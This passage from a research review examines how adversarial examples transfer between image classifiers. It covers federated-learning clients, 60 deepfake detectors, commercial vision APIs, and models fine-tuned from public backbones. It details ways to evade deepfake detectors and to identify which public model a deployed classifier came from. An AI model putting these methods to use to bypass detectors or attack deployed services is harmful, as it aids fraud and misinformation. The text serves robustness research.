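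Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with models fine-tuned from ImageNet classifiers. Cutout barely affected alignment here. They suggest that this is because blanking out pixels during fine-tuning does not make a model forget the complete images it saw in pretraining. The alterations that changed the labels still had a large effect. With a budget of 16/255, the transfer rate to a DenseNet-121 was 81.4% from an ordinary surrogate and 18.3% from one fine-tuned with the strongest CutMix setting, even though the surrogates and the target had all been pretrained on ImageNet.

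All of this evidence comes from distorting one dataset. It supports the claim that a shifted distribution makes attacks less effective, but it doesn't show how large the shift is between, for example, two companies' collections of X-rays.

### Targets with entirely different classes

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues make targeted attacks using a surrogate that has no output for the class the attacker wants. They aim for one of the surrogate's own classes instead. For example, if the surrogate has a "lizard" output but no "snake" output, they aim for "lizard" to try to make the target model predict "snake".

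In their two-stage attack, the attacker first sends ordinary pictures from the surrogate's classes to the target and records its outputs. If the target labels most lizards as snakes, lizard is a good stand-in for snake. The attacker then perturbs a picture on the surrogate so that it resembles a lizard, in the hope that the target will classify it as a snake. The first stage means that this is not a zero-query attack, but the best stand-ins were mostly the ones a person would guess, and they hardly depended on the target's architecture.

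For the main test, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad categories and trained the surrogates on 15 and the targets on the other 15. They attacked two surrogates jointly with a budget of 16/255. They made a picture resemble the stand-in class either by raising the surrogate's output for that class or by making the picture's features inside the surrogate look like those of that class. The table gives results for the feature attack, averaged over six targets, as a share of the images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

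| Class the attacker wanted | Stand-in class | Any wrong answer | The wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (terrier or retriever) | Spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Spider | 45.9% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |

The attack on outputs produced the wanted class at most 14% of the time on average, probably because the boundaries between the surrogate's classes don't apply to a target with different classes, whereas both models may have learned to detect scales or wheels. A good stand-in for the wanted class did not guarantee success. The target often classified boats as large vehicles, yet perturbing pictures towards "boat" almost never made it classify them as "large vehicle". Success also depended on the starting picture. Attacks aimed at "snake" worked on 84% of pictures of monkeys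 but only 32% of pictures of clothing.

Inkawhich and colleagues point out that the best of these rates match or exceed the roughly 50% that the strongest targeted attacks had reached between ordinary ImageNet models, which share all their classes. That comparison makes their attack look stronger than it is, because it is easier to hit one class out of 15 than one out of 1,000.

Their final experiment allows a fairer comparison. They attacked models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, using surrogates trained on ImageNet. Eight of the 20 target classes, such as "carousel" and "volcano", exist in both datasets, and the other 12 needed a stand-in from ImageNet, such as a mountain tent for a campsite. Averaging their results gives a targeted success rate of 44% for the shared classes and 26% for the others. For any wrong answer, the averages are 89% and 84%. Not having the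 right class therefore made very little difference to an attacker who only wanted the model to fail and much more to one who wanted a particular answer, though the two groups of classes may also differ in how easy they are to imitate.

### Attackers who supplied some of the training data

In federated learning, an attacker can hold part of the training data by taking part in the training. Many participants, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. A central server sends out the current weights, each client trains them a little on its own data, and the server averages the results and sends them out for another round. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard phone keyboard this way, and anyone who installs the app can take part.

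*Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) considers clients who contribute honestly during training, which gives the server nothing to detect, and attack afterwards. Li and colleagues assume that the app hides the model's weights from its users, so the attackers have only their own data. They pool this data, train a surrogate on it and use the surrogate to make adversarial examples.

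In their main experiment, Li and colleagues split CIFAR-10 equally among 100 clients and trained a ResNet-50 with federated learning. The attack was ten-step projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. They calculated the transfer rate using only images that both models had classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the surrogate.

| Share of the clients' data held | Basic surrogate | Surrogate with ImageNet pretraining and augmented data |
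|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 3% | 36% |
| 2% | about 3% | 48% |
| 5% | not stated | 70% |
| 7% | not stated | 80% |
| 20% | 90% | not stated |
| 100% | 72% | not stated |

A stronger attack, AutoAttack, exceeded 80% using data from only three clients. Three colluding clients out of a hundred could therefore be a serious threat, although the same share of an app's billion users would be 30 million people.

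Shared data explains only part of the rise from 3% to 90%. A surrogate trained on more images is also more accurate, and one that can barely classify the pictures produces poor attacks whatever data it was trained on. ImageNet pretraining and augmentation raised the rate twelvefold for a client with 1% of the data, without adding any images from the target's training set. To isolate the effect of sharing, Li and colleagues also trained surrogates on images from the same distribution that were not used in the federated training. These worked less well than surrogates trained on the clients' own data, which suggests that sharing the actual images does help the attacker. Surrogates trained on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures but different classes, also did poorly.

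Attackers who held all the target's training data had a lower transfer rate than those who held a fifth of it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate's training method, which they say becomes the main obstacle once the surrogate is accurate enough. They had trained the surrogate in the ordinary way, on all its data at once, whereas the target was an average of many separately trained models. When they divided the attackers' data among simulated clients and trained the surrogate by federated learning too, the transfer rate kept rising with the amount of data and reached 99%.

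The same pattern appeared among models that had all learned from the full dataset. The transfer rate was 99.8% between two federated models and 91.5% between two ordinary ones, but 71.9% from an ordinary surrogate to a federated target. With a simpler network, the last figure was 56.6%. Even when models share all their training data, other differences can still affect transfer substantially, as the choice of optimiser did in the seed experiments.

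Attacks from ordinary surrogates transferred less often when Li and colleagues spread the training images over more clients, gave the clients more uneven mixtures of classes, or averaged more clients in each round. An operator could average more clients as a modest defence, but this would not work against attackers who imitate the federated training.

In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) study FedProx, a version of federated learning in which each client keeps a personal model that may differ somewhat from the average. The attacker is again a client, but this one can read the weights of its personal model and uses that model as the surrogate against another client. Xiong and colleagues vary how similar the clients' data are, rather than how much of the data the attacker holds.

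Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that both clients begin each round with the same weights. Every training step then moves a client's weights by an amount that depends on how common each class is in its data. If p_A(c) is the share of class c in the attacker's data and p_T(c) its share in the target's, the two models drift apart in proportion to

Σ |p_T(c) − p_A(c)|, summed over all classes

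and the more they drift apart, the more their losses on the same adversarial example can differ. (The formula printed in the theorem adds up the differences without making them positive, which would always give zero, but the experiments use the version above.) This is only an upper limit. Clients with similar data must end up with similar losses, but clients with different data need not end up with different ones.

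In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the gap between the two clients' losses tended to grow with the difference between their data, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5. Attacks also succeeded less often when the two clients' weights were further apart. But these differences gave an undefended client almost no protection. With a budget of 8/255, all four attacks that Xiong and colleagues tried cut ordinary FedProx models' accuracy to below 1%, whether the clients had the same mixture of classes or very uneven ones.

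Li and colleagues' attackers, who had data but no weights, reached similar rates only by imitating the federated training with a large share of the data. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Xiong and colleagues used different networks and ran their attacks for 100 steps instead of ten. Still, the results suggest that a recent copy of the shared weights helps an attacker more than a sizeable part of the training set.

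## A comparison of sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues measured several kinds of sharing in one experiment, which avoided the difficulty of comparing separate studies. They trained 60 deepfake detectors and used each as a surrogate against the other 59, giving 3,540 ordered surrogate-target pairs for each attack. The best detectors judge a video one frame at a time (Neekhara, 2021, *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*), so an attacker who wants a fake video to pass as real can perturb every frame.

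The 60 detectors cover every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three of the architectures are convolutional networks (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three are vision transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Each model was pretrained on either ImageNet or face recognition, and Mamede and colleagues then fine-tuned all of its weights. Four of the training sets contain one type of fake each: swapped faces, faces animated with someone else's expressions, wholly synthetic faces, and edited faces. The fifth contains all four types.

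They ran two attacks on each detector, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On average, each attack's examples fooled the surrogate (the detector used to make them) more than 99.7% of the time, so failures on the surrogate can't explain a low transfer rate. The transfer rates count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

### Changing one factor at a time

To measure the effect of shared pretraining, Mamede and colleagues hold the architectures and training sets of both models fixed. For example, suppose the surrogate is a Swin-T trained on swapped faces and the target is a ResNet-34 trained on edited faces. Each model can be pretrained on either ImageNet or face recognition, so the pair has four versions, two with matching pretraining and two with different pretraining. The gain from shared pretraining is the average transfer rate of the matching versions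 minus that of the mismatched ones. They average this gain over 870 combinations of architectures and training sets.

They measured the other gains the same way. For architecture, they fixed the pretraining and training sets of both models. For training data, they fixed the architectures and pretraining, and left out the detectors trained on all four types of fake because their data overlap with every other set. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The second attack is the Carlini–Wagner attack, averaged over random transformations of the image.

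| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | Averaged Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Only the architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

The three largest gains under each attack differed widely in size, and their order depended on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the gain from a shared architecture was more than twice the gain from shared pretraining. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, shared pretraining and shared training data each produced a larger gain than a shared architecture. These patterns held when Mamede and colleagues dropped any one architecture or training set from the analysis.

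The gain seems to come from matching the surrogate's pretraining to the target's, not from one kind of pretraining producing better surrogates. Attacks from face-recognition detectors on ImageNet detectors did not succeed significantly more often than attacks in the opposite direction. But under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the estimated difference was 6 points with a wide margin of error, so a moderate difference is still possible.

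The gain from shared training data is harder to interpret because all 60 detectors learned from the same genuine pictures. Training sets counted as "different" therefore differ only in their fakes. The gain from sharing an entire training set rather than none of it could be larger than the gain measured here.

Detectors trained on one type of fake were also often poor at recognising other types. Mamede and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random genuine picture. Guessing would score 50%. The single-type detectors averaged 93.1% on their own type, but the average over all detectors was only 75.3% on a mixture of types and 62.6% on a separate collection of fakes. A surrogate trained on the same type of fake as the target is therefore better at recognising the fakes that the target recognises, as well as more similar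 to the target. Either difference could have contributed to the 19-point gain.

Each detector comes from a single training run, so seed variation could matter for the 3-point gains, but probably not for the 20-point ones.

### Why the ranking depends on the attack

AutoAttack is a set of attacks, including versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. Researchers use it mainly to measure how well a model withstands an attacker who has its weights. It isn't designed to avoid perturbations that work only on the surrogate.

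In this version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, each step averages the gradient over randomly transformed copies of the image. Such transformations can include small shifts, blurring and compression. A perturbation has to work on most of the copies, so it can't depend on the exact position of a few pixels. Neekhara had earlier proposed averaging over transformations to make attacks transfer better between deepfake detectors.

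This suggests a reason for the change in ranking. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, and an AutoAttack perturbation may depend on where the patch boundaries fall. Another network with the same architecture has the same boundaries, but one with a different architecture may not. Averaging over transformations should remove much of the perturbation that depends on such details and leave changes to larger patterns that the surrogate learned to detect. Those patterns depend on the training data, so a target trained on the same data may detect them too, even if its architecture is different.

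Mamede and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they did not measure the detectors' gradients or features. They also didn't run the Carlini–Wagner attack without the averaging, and the two attacks differ in other ways, including the quantity each is designed to increase. The cause could therefore be something other than the averaging. The explanation probably isn't just that the Carlini–Wagner attack transfers better overall. A stronger attack could easily increase the gains from pretraining and data, but there's no obvious reason for it to cut the gain from architecture by 9 points.

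### Few pairs with the same pretraining share weights

Most of the model pairs behind the pretraining gains never shared any weights, so the gains can't simply be the effect of starting from the same public weights. For example, a Swin-T and a ResNet-34 that were both pretrained on ImageNet learned the same task from the same pictures, but they can't share weights because the two networks have different structures.

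Two detectors start from the same checkpoint only if they have the same architecture and pretraining. There are 12 checkpoints, each used for five detectors, which gives 240 ordered pairs, or about 14% of the 1,740 pairs with the same pretraining. None of the pairs with the same training data share a checkpoint, since two detectors with the same checkpoint and training set would be the same detector.

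Mamede and colleagues don't give an average for these 240 pairs, but their published averages put limits on it. Let a, b, c and d be the average transfer rates under AutoAttack for the four groups in the table below. They have to satisfy

240a + 300b + 1,500c + 1,500d = 3,540 × 7.21

40(a − c) + 50(b − d) ≈ 90 × 22.34

120(a − b) + 750(c − d) ≈ 870 × 9.39

The first equation uses the overall average transfer rate of 7.21%. The second and third reproduce the gains from architecture and pretraining, and the multipliers are the numbers of matched comparisons of each kind. These equations are approximate because they ignore whether a pair shares training data, which makes little difference under AutoAttack. Three equations can't determine four unknown transfer rates, but because no rate can be below zero, each is limited to a range.

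| Surrogate and target | Ordered pairs | Implied average transfer rate under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Same architecture and pretraining, so the same checkpoint | 240 | about 35% to 59% |
| (b) Same architecture, different pretraining | 300 | at most about 18% |
| (c) Different architecture, same pretraining | 1,500 | about 4% to 8% |
| (d) Different architecture and pretraining | 1,500 | at most about 3% |

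A shared checkpoint helped AutoAttack far more than the 9.4-point gain from pretraining suggests. Shared pretraining added at most about 8 points when the detectors had different architectures, but at least 15, and perhaps more than 50, when they had the same one. The 22.3-point gain from architecture partly reflects shared checkpoints, because in 40 of its 90 comparisons the pairs with the same architecture also had the same checkpoint. Where the pretraining differed, a shared architecture added at most about 18 points.

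This is fairly good evidence that shared weights matter but isn't conclusive, because the experiment has no second, separately pretrained ImageNet checkpoint for any architecture. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the same calculation gives a range too wide to be useful.

Fine-tuning had changed all the weights in these detectors, so the surrogate and target shared only their starting point. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) studied fake-image detectors that keep a public backbone's weights unchanged. They found that attacks made with the target's backbone often had success rates close to those of white-box attacks, while attacks made with a different backbone worked much less often.

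### The best of many surrogates

The transfer rate averaged 7.2% under AutoAttack and 19.5% under the Carlini–Wagner attack across all pairs. An attacker who knows nothing about the target and picks one of these surrogates at random can expect similar rates. Mamede and colleagues also report a rate of 64.5%, but it measures something else.

For each image and target, they counted a success if any of the adversarial versions made on a pool of surrogates fooled the target, however many others failed. They call this an oracle because it amounts to always choosing the right surrogate. The table gives the oracle's average success rate with two pools. The strict pool leaves out every surrogate that shares the target's architecture or training data.

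| Attack | Average over single surrogates | Best of all other detectors | Best of the strict pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 7.2% | 91.9% | 29.7% |
| Averaged Carlini–Wagner | 19.5% | 90.0% | 62.6% |
| Either attack | not stated | 96.4% | 64.5% |

With both attacks, the strict pool contains between 60 and 80 adversarial versions of each image. With that many attempts, a combined success rate of 64.5% doesn't require any single good surrogate. For example, 80 independent attempts, each with a 1.3% chance of success, would fool the target at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some images are easier to attack than others.

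The 64.5% is therefore an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve by choosing one ready-made example per image from this pool. To reach it, the attacker would have to know which surrogate works for each image, and the only sure way to find out is to try the examples on the target. A zero-query attacker can't do this, but someone who uploads fakes to a website and sees which ones it blocks could, although dozens of nearly identical uploads might attract attention.

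It is not an upper bound for every kind of attacker. An attacker could compute a single perturbation against many surrogates jointly, as the attack on Google's Magika did, and that might work better than any example in the pool.

The strict pool also doesn't show what happens when the surrogate and target are unrelated. Half of its surrogates had the same kind of pretraining as the target, which added 21 points on average under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and all of them had learned from the same genuine pictures as the target. Mamede and colleagues conclude that hiding the model and its training data does not protect a detector from attackers who can probe it. The result supports that conclusion for a target whose architecture and fakes are secret, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work if the pretraining were also secret and the attacker guessed it wrongly.

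The oracle results do show that a low average transfer rate is poor evidence that a detector is robust. Every target had an oracle success rate of at least 63% when the pool included all other detectors and both attacks. A company that tested its detector against one badly chosen surrogate could easily miss this vulnerability.

### Commercial vision services

In *TREND* and the deepfake study, the researchers knew how every target had been trained. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested commercial services whose training is secret, and found that pretraining the surrogate sometimes made attacks less successful. The researchers trained ResNet surrogates with and without ImageNet pretraining, and sent adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. The tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and telling men from women in photographs,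 a task Google's service did not offer.

In the object task, each service returns several labels from its own vocabulary, so the researchers matched these labels to the ten classes by hand and ignored those with low confidence. An attack counted as an untargeted success if no label for the correct class remained. It counted as a targeted success if the service returned the wrong class that the surrogate had predicted, even if the attack had not aimed for any particular class. The rates in the table are shares of all adversarial images sent, averaged over the services.

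| Measure | Average rate | Change with a pretrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, untargeted | 14.0% | −1.8 points |
| Objects, targeted | 6.6% | +2.0 points |
| Women classified as men | 6.0% | +1.9 points |
| Men classified as women | 6.7% | +1.3 points |

The researchers conclude that the similarity of two models is very hard to define, since a pretrained surrogate should improve both object measures if it is more like the target and worsen both if it is less like it. They suggest that harder tasks have many more good solutions, so pretraining may lead the surrogate to a different solution from the target's. The boundaries between classes would then differ more, but the direction towards a given class might still be similar. They did not test this. They also fine-tuned only the last layer for objects but the whole network for gender, so the tasks' difficulty may not be what caused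 their results to differ.

The untargeted measure may be a poor test of whether the surrogate and target share weaknesses. Its correlation with the length of the perturbation was above 0.8, and the analysis of pretraining did not control for length. In a separate test, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every colour value by the full budget of 0.1, trying up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. These patterns used no gradients, but they made the services miss the correct class 16.5% to 39.1% of the time, well above each service's average for the ordinary attacks.

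Strong disturbances can evidently hide an object from these services even without exploiting a weakness that the services share with the surrogate. Strength alone is less likely to make a service repeat the surrogate's particular mistake. The 2-point gain in targeted success is therefore probably better evidence about relatedness than the 1.8-point loss in untargeted success, although both effects are small.

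The services' unknown pretraining could explain some of the disagreement with the deepfake results. Amazon reports having access to billions of images a day and continually learning from new data. If a service learned mostly from private images, its pretraining would differ from that of an ImageNet surrogate. Under AutoAttack, adversarial examples transferred between deepfake detectors with different pretraining only 2% to 3% of the time, so an attacker should expect little help from a mismatched surrogate.

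But this can't explain why pretraining helped on one object measure and hurt on the other. The surrogates and services were the same for both measures, and so was any pretraining the services had. The two studies also make different comparisons. Mamede and colleagues used only pretrained surrogates and varied only their match with the target, whereas *Transfer Attacks Revisited* compared pretrained surrogates with surrogates trained from scratch.

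Pretraining can increase transfer on one task and reduce it on another, even when researchers know how both models were pretrained. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of models that both started from ImageNet weights with pairs that both started from random weights. ImageNet pretraining increased transfer for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, even between different architectures, but reduced it for images of lymph-node tissue.

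Bortsova and colleagues also found that transfer increased more where pretraining improved accuracy more. In the object task, pretraining improved the surrogates' accuracy by only about 5%. If the same pattern holds for commercial services, one would expect a small effect, whatever pretraining the services used.

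## Image classifiers fine-tuned from a known public backbone

The commercial services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* kept their training secret, so an attacker had to guess what the surrogate should resemble. Smaller organisations often fine-tune one of a few popular public models, sometimes by following a tutorial, and an attacker may be able to work out which one.

### Copying another image's features

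In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) call the public model the teacher and the private model built from it the student. The student's developer replaces the teacher's last layer and freezes the first K layers, so training changes only the later ones.

Let T(x) be the features that the teacher computes at layer K for an image x. The student computes the same features, because its first K layers are identical, and its answer is

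S(x) = h(T(x))

where h stands for all the student's later layers. The attacker doesn't know h. But suppose they alter a photograph of Alice until its features at layer K equal those of a photograph of Bob. The later layers then receive exactly the same input for both photographs, so they must give the same answer, whatever their weights are.

An exact match is rarely possible with a small perturbation, so the attacker makes the distance between the two sets of features as small as the perturbation budget allows. Wang and colleagues set this budget using DSSIM, which estimates how distorted an image looks to a person, starting at 0 for identical images and rising with distortion. If the developer has retrained any of the first K layers, matching the teacher's features no longer guarantees matching the student's.

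They tested the attack on four students. The rates in the table are shares of 1,000 attempts, all on images that the student had classified correctly. For the untargeted attack, they tried to match five different images and kept the closest match.

| Student's task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
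| 43 types of traffic sign | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| 102 types of flower | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack succeeds less often on students with fewer frozen layers, but the four students also differ in their classes and perturbation budgets, and the flower model has a different architecture. The iris model was so sensitive to noise that almost any perturbation made it fail.

Attacks on different layers of the same student are better evidence. On traffic signs, the attack worked best at layer 10, the last frozen layer. It worked less well at deeper layers, which had been retrained, and at shallower ones. Shallow layers respond to lines and edges, and a faint perturbation can't easily give one picture the lines and edges of another. On faces, success exceeded 88% at layers 13 to 15 but was about 1% at layer 10 and below. The attacker therefore does best by targeting the deepest frozen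 layer.

Full fine-tuning protected the flower student fairly well but doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues followed a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch to build a classifier that tells ants from bees. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when they trained only the last layer and 87.4% when they trained every layer. They think the low learning rate and short training left the weights nearly unchanged. In *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) also expect the attack to survive when the developer has only slightly tuned the early layers.

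Retraining more layers also takes more data than many developers have. With 50 pictures of each person instead of 90, retraining just two more layers of the face student reduced its accuracy to 19.1%, compared with 97.7% when only the last layer was trained.

Attacking the teacher's predictions worked far less well. When Wang and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the teacher's original classifier, fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled any student. They attribute this to the difference between the teacher's and the students' last layers. The choice of attack may also have contributed, since Carlini–Wagner examples with no margin seldom transferred even between copies of one classifier in the seed experiments.

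The attacker also has to know which teacher the student came from. If the developer trained only the last layer, a few queries can reveal the teacher. The student's raw scores for an image x are then W T(x) + b, where T(x) is the teacher's features and W and b are the last layer's weights and constants. To test a candidate teacher, the attacker queries the student with an image for which the candidate's features are all close to zero. If the candidate is right, the scores are close to b, whose values are nearly equal; otherwise they are uneven.

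Wang and colleagues used an index of unevenness, which runs from 0 to 1, to identify the public model (the teacher) from which a model (the student) was fine-tuned. In a test with seven students, the index was below 0.06 for the right teacher and above 0.44 for every wrong one. After identifying the teacher, they fooled students built with Google's tools in 96.5% of attempts and students built with Microsoft's tools in 99.4%. The identification method fails on students with more retrained layers.

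### Moving features away from where they started

An attacker who would be satisfied with any wrong answer doesn't need a second image to imitate. They can simply push the features as far as possible from their original position. If f is the backbone and δ the perturbation, let

d = f(x + δ) − f(x)

The feature displacement is the length of d, ‖d‖. Some attacks measure the angle between the two sets of features instead.

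Displacement survives a change of head because it happens before the head does anything. Suppose the new head is a single layer that gives class i the score wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ. The perturbation changes the lead of the correct class i over a wrong class j by

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · d

and the answer changes if this removes the lead over any wrong class. The attacker doesn't know the head's weights, but the larger d is, the more it can change the scores of whatever head the developer attached.

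Unlike an exact feature match, displacing the features by d is not guaranteed to fool a head. It has no effect if the head's weights are orthogonal to d. As with the rotated features in Gupta and colleagues' proof, a random direction has on average a small fraction of the best direction's effect on the score gap between two given classes, about 1.8% for ResNet-50's 2,048 features. Real attacks probably do much better than random, because heads rely on the directions in which features differ most between images, and perturbations are likely to move features in many of the same directions. A head with many classes is also easier to fool because there are more wrong classes it could predict.

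The same reasoning applies when fine-tuning changes the backbone itself. Write the fine-tuned backbone as f(x) + r(x), where r(x) is the change that fine-tuning made to the features of x. The perturbation then moves the target's features by

d + [r(x + δ) − r(x)]

If fine-tuning shifts the features of the original and the altered image by the same amount, the bracketed term is zero and the attack is not weakened, however large the shift. Fine-tuning helps the defender only when it changes how the features respond to the perturbation. Such changes disrupt a matching attack more easily because it has to bring the features close to a particular point, while a displacement attack only has to move them far from where they started.

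Several experiments show that displacing a backbone's features can disrupt models with different heads. In *Headless Horseman* (2020), an attack that used no information about the target's classes reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 40%. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes an attack on the internal structure of vision transformers, including CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The attack disrupted classification, captioning, image search, object segmentation and depth estimation.

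An attacker who guesses the wrong backbone may still have some success or almost none, depending on the backbones involved. Musso and colleagues made perturbations on one public backbone and tried them on fake-image detectors built on another. About 56% worked between CLIP and a transformer called Swin. Only 8% to 10% of the perturbations made on those two worked on detectors built on DINOv2, but perturbations made on DINOv2 fooled detectors built on the other two about 30% of the time.

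### How close fine-tuned models stay to their base

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured how much fine-tuning changes a network. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches. They also trained the same architecture on each dataset from random weights.

They compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange a set of images. CKA is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation or scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

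| Pair of networks | X-rays, first layer | X-rays, last block | Clip art, first layer | Clip art, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network and its base | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two networks fine-tuned from one base | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Two networks trained from scratch | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Fine-tuned networks mostly resembled their base, and each other, far more than networks trained from scratch resembled each other. But in networks fine-tuned on X-rays, the last block, which displacement attacks usually target, had a similarity to the base of only 0.05, about the same as between two unrelated networks. For a task far from ImageNet, the inherited similarity may be mainly in early layers, which are harder to exploit.

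The near-zero values for networks trained from scratch are surprising. Gupta and colleagues' rotation-invariant measure gave much higher values for independently developed language models. The ranking in the table is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps between values.

The distances between networks' weights show a similar pattern. On clip art, the distance was 178 between two fine-tuned networks and 822 between two trained from scratch. The distances also differed by a factor of about four on photographs and sketches, but the difference was much smaller on X-rays, where they were 200 and 255.

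Neyshabur and colleagues also mixed the weights of two networks, θ₁ and θ₂, using the formula (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1. Mixtures of two fine-tuned networks worked about as well as the originals, and sometimes slightly better, even when the two had been trained on different kinds of images. Mixtures of two networks trained from scratch worked much worse, even if both had started from the same random weights. A shared starting point therefore keeps two networks close only if it has already been pretrained.

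Wang and colleagues provide a test of whether closeness matters for adversarial attacks, which Neyshabur and colleagues didn't run. They retrained the face student so that its features at the attacked layer moved away from the teacher's. Its accuracy fell by 3 points, while the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.9%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 91.5% of the time, so the features had moved far enough to stop most perturbations from producing the attacker's chosen label, but not far enough to stop them from causing errors.

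### Fine-tuned pairs against independent pairs

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, directly compared transfer between related and unrelated networks. They made adversarial examples on one network, A, and tried them on another, B, whose training differed in three ways:

- **Independent:** B started from random weights.
- **Common start:** A and B were fine-tuned separately from a third network.
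- **Parent and child:** B was fine-tuned from A.

In the clearest case, A was trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and B on 74 US postal service digits from USPS. The third network was trained on photos of house numbers. The attack took a single gradient step and could change each pixel by up to about 16 of 255 levels. It made B misclassify fewer than 20% of the images B had originally classified correctly when the networks were independent, 29.4% when they shared a starting point, and 82.5% when B was fine-tuned from A.

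This is a large effect, but 74 images can't have changed the parent much, so parent and child were probably nearly the same network. The child also inherited its parent's training on MNIST, which the independent network lacked. The missing control is a second network trained separately on MNIST and then fine-tuned on the same 74 digits. Training it would have taken little compute, since these networks have only five layers.

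Examples made on the parent also fooled the child more often than examples made on the child itself. A true white-box worst case can't be weaker than a transfer attack, so a single gradient step is a poor way to find the worst case.

A common start didn't always help the attacker. To allow for differences in B's robustness, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* compares its accuracy under the transfer attack, a_b, with its accuracy under the white-box attack, a_w:

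γ = (a_b − a_w)/a_w

A lower value means better transfer, and related networks usually had lower values than independent ones. In one case, though, transfer was worse between related networks than between independent ones. Their shared starting network had been trained on MNIST, while A and B were trained on coloured digits, and the researchers suspect that MNIST was too different from the later tasks. Consistent with this, a separate test found that attacks on an MNIST classifier transferred better from a parent trained on other handwritten digits than from one trained on house numbers.

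### Inherited non-robust features

Networks often rely on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can disturb. If a base model has learned such patterns, its fine-tuned versions may keep using them. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) looked for this in ResNet-18 classifiers on seven datasets. The table gives accuracy on three of them, before and after a ten-step white-box attack with a small perturbation budget.

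| Dataset | Trained from scratch | All weights fine-tuned | Only the head trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% → 40.2% | 89.8% → 15.7% | 86.5% → 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% → 57.3% | 95.5% → 1.3% | 78.5% → 0.0% |
| Noisy letters of the alphabet | 100% → 99.9% | 99.9% → 2.9% | 59.6% → 0.0% |

Pretraining made the pet classifier much more accurate, but it barely helped on CIFAR-10 and the letters, and it left those networks extremely fragile.

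Zhang, Sang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned networks inherit their fragility from the pretrained model, since fragility alone doesn't prove this. They used universal perturbations, each designed to work on many different images. One made on the finished letter classifier already worked during the first batches of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much about letters. On the other datasets, perturbations made on the ImageNet model greatly reduced the accuracy of fine-tuned networks but hardly affected networks trained from scratch.

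The timing result is good evidence that the letter classifier's weakness came from pretraining. The second result is less clear, because the networks trained from scratch were harder to fool in general. Testing the same fine-tuned classifiers on perturbations from an unrelated network would show how much of the damage depended on the inherited weights.

Mamede and colleagues consider inherited non-robust features a plausible reason why shared pretraining helped attacks on deepfake detectors. For this to explain cases where two detectors shared pretraining data but not weights, both would have had to learn the same non-robust features separately, which may well happen.

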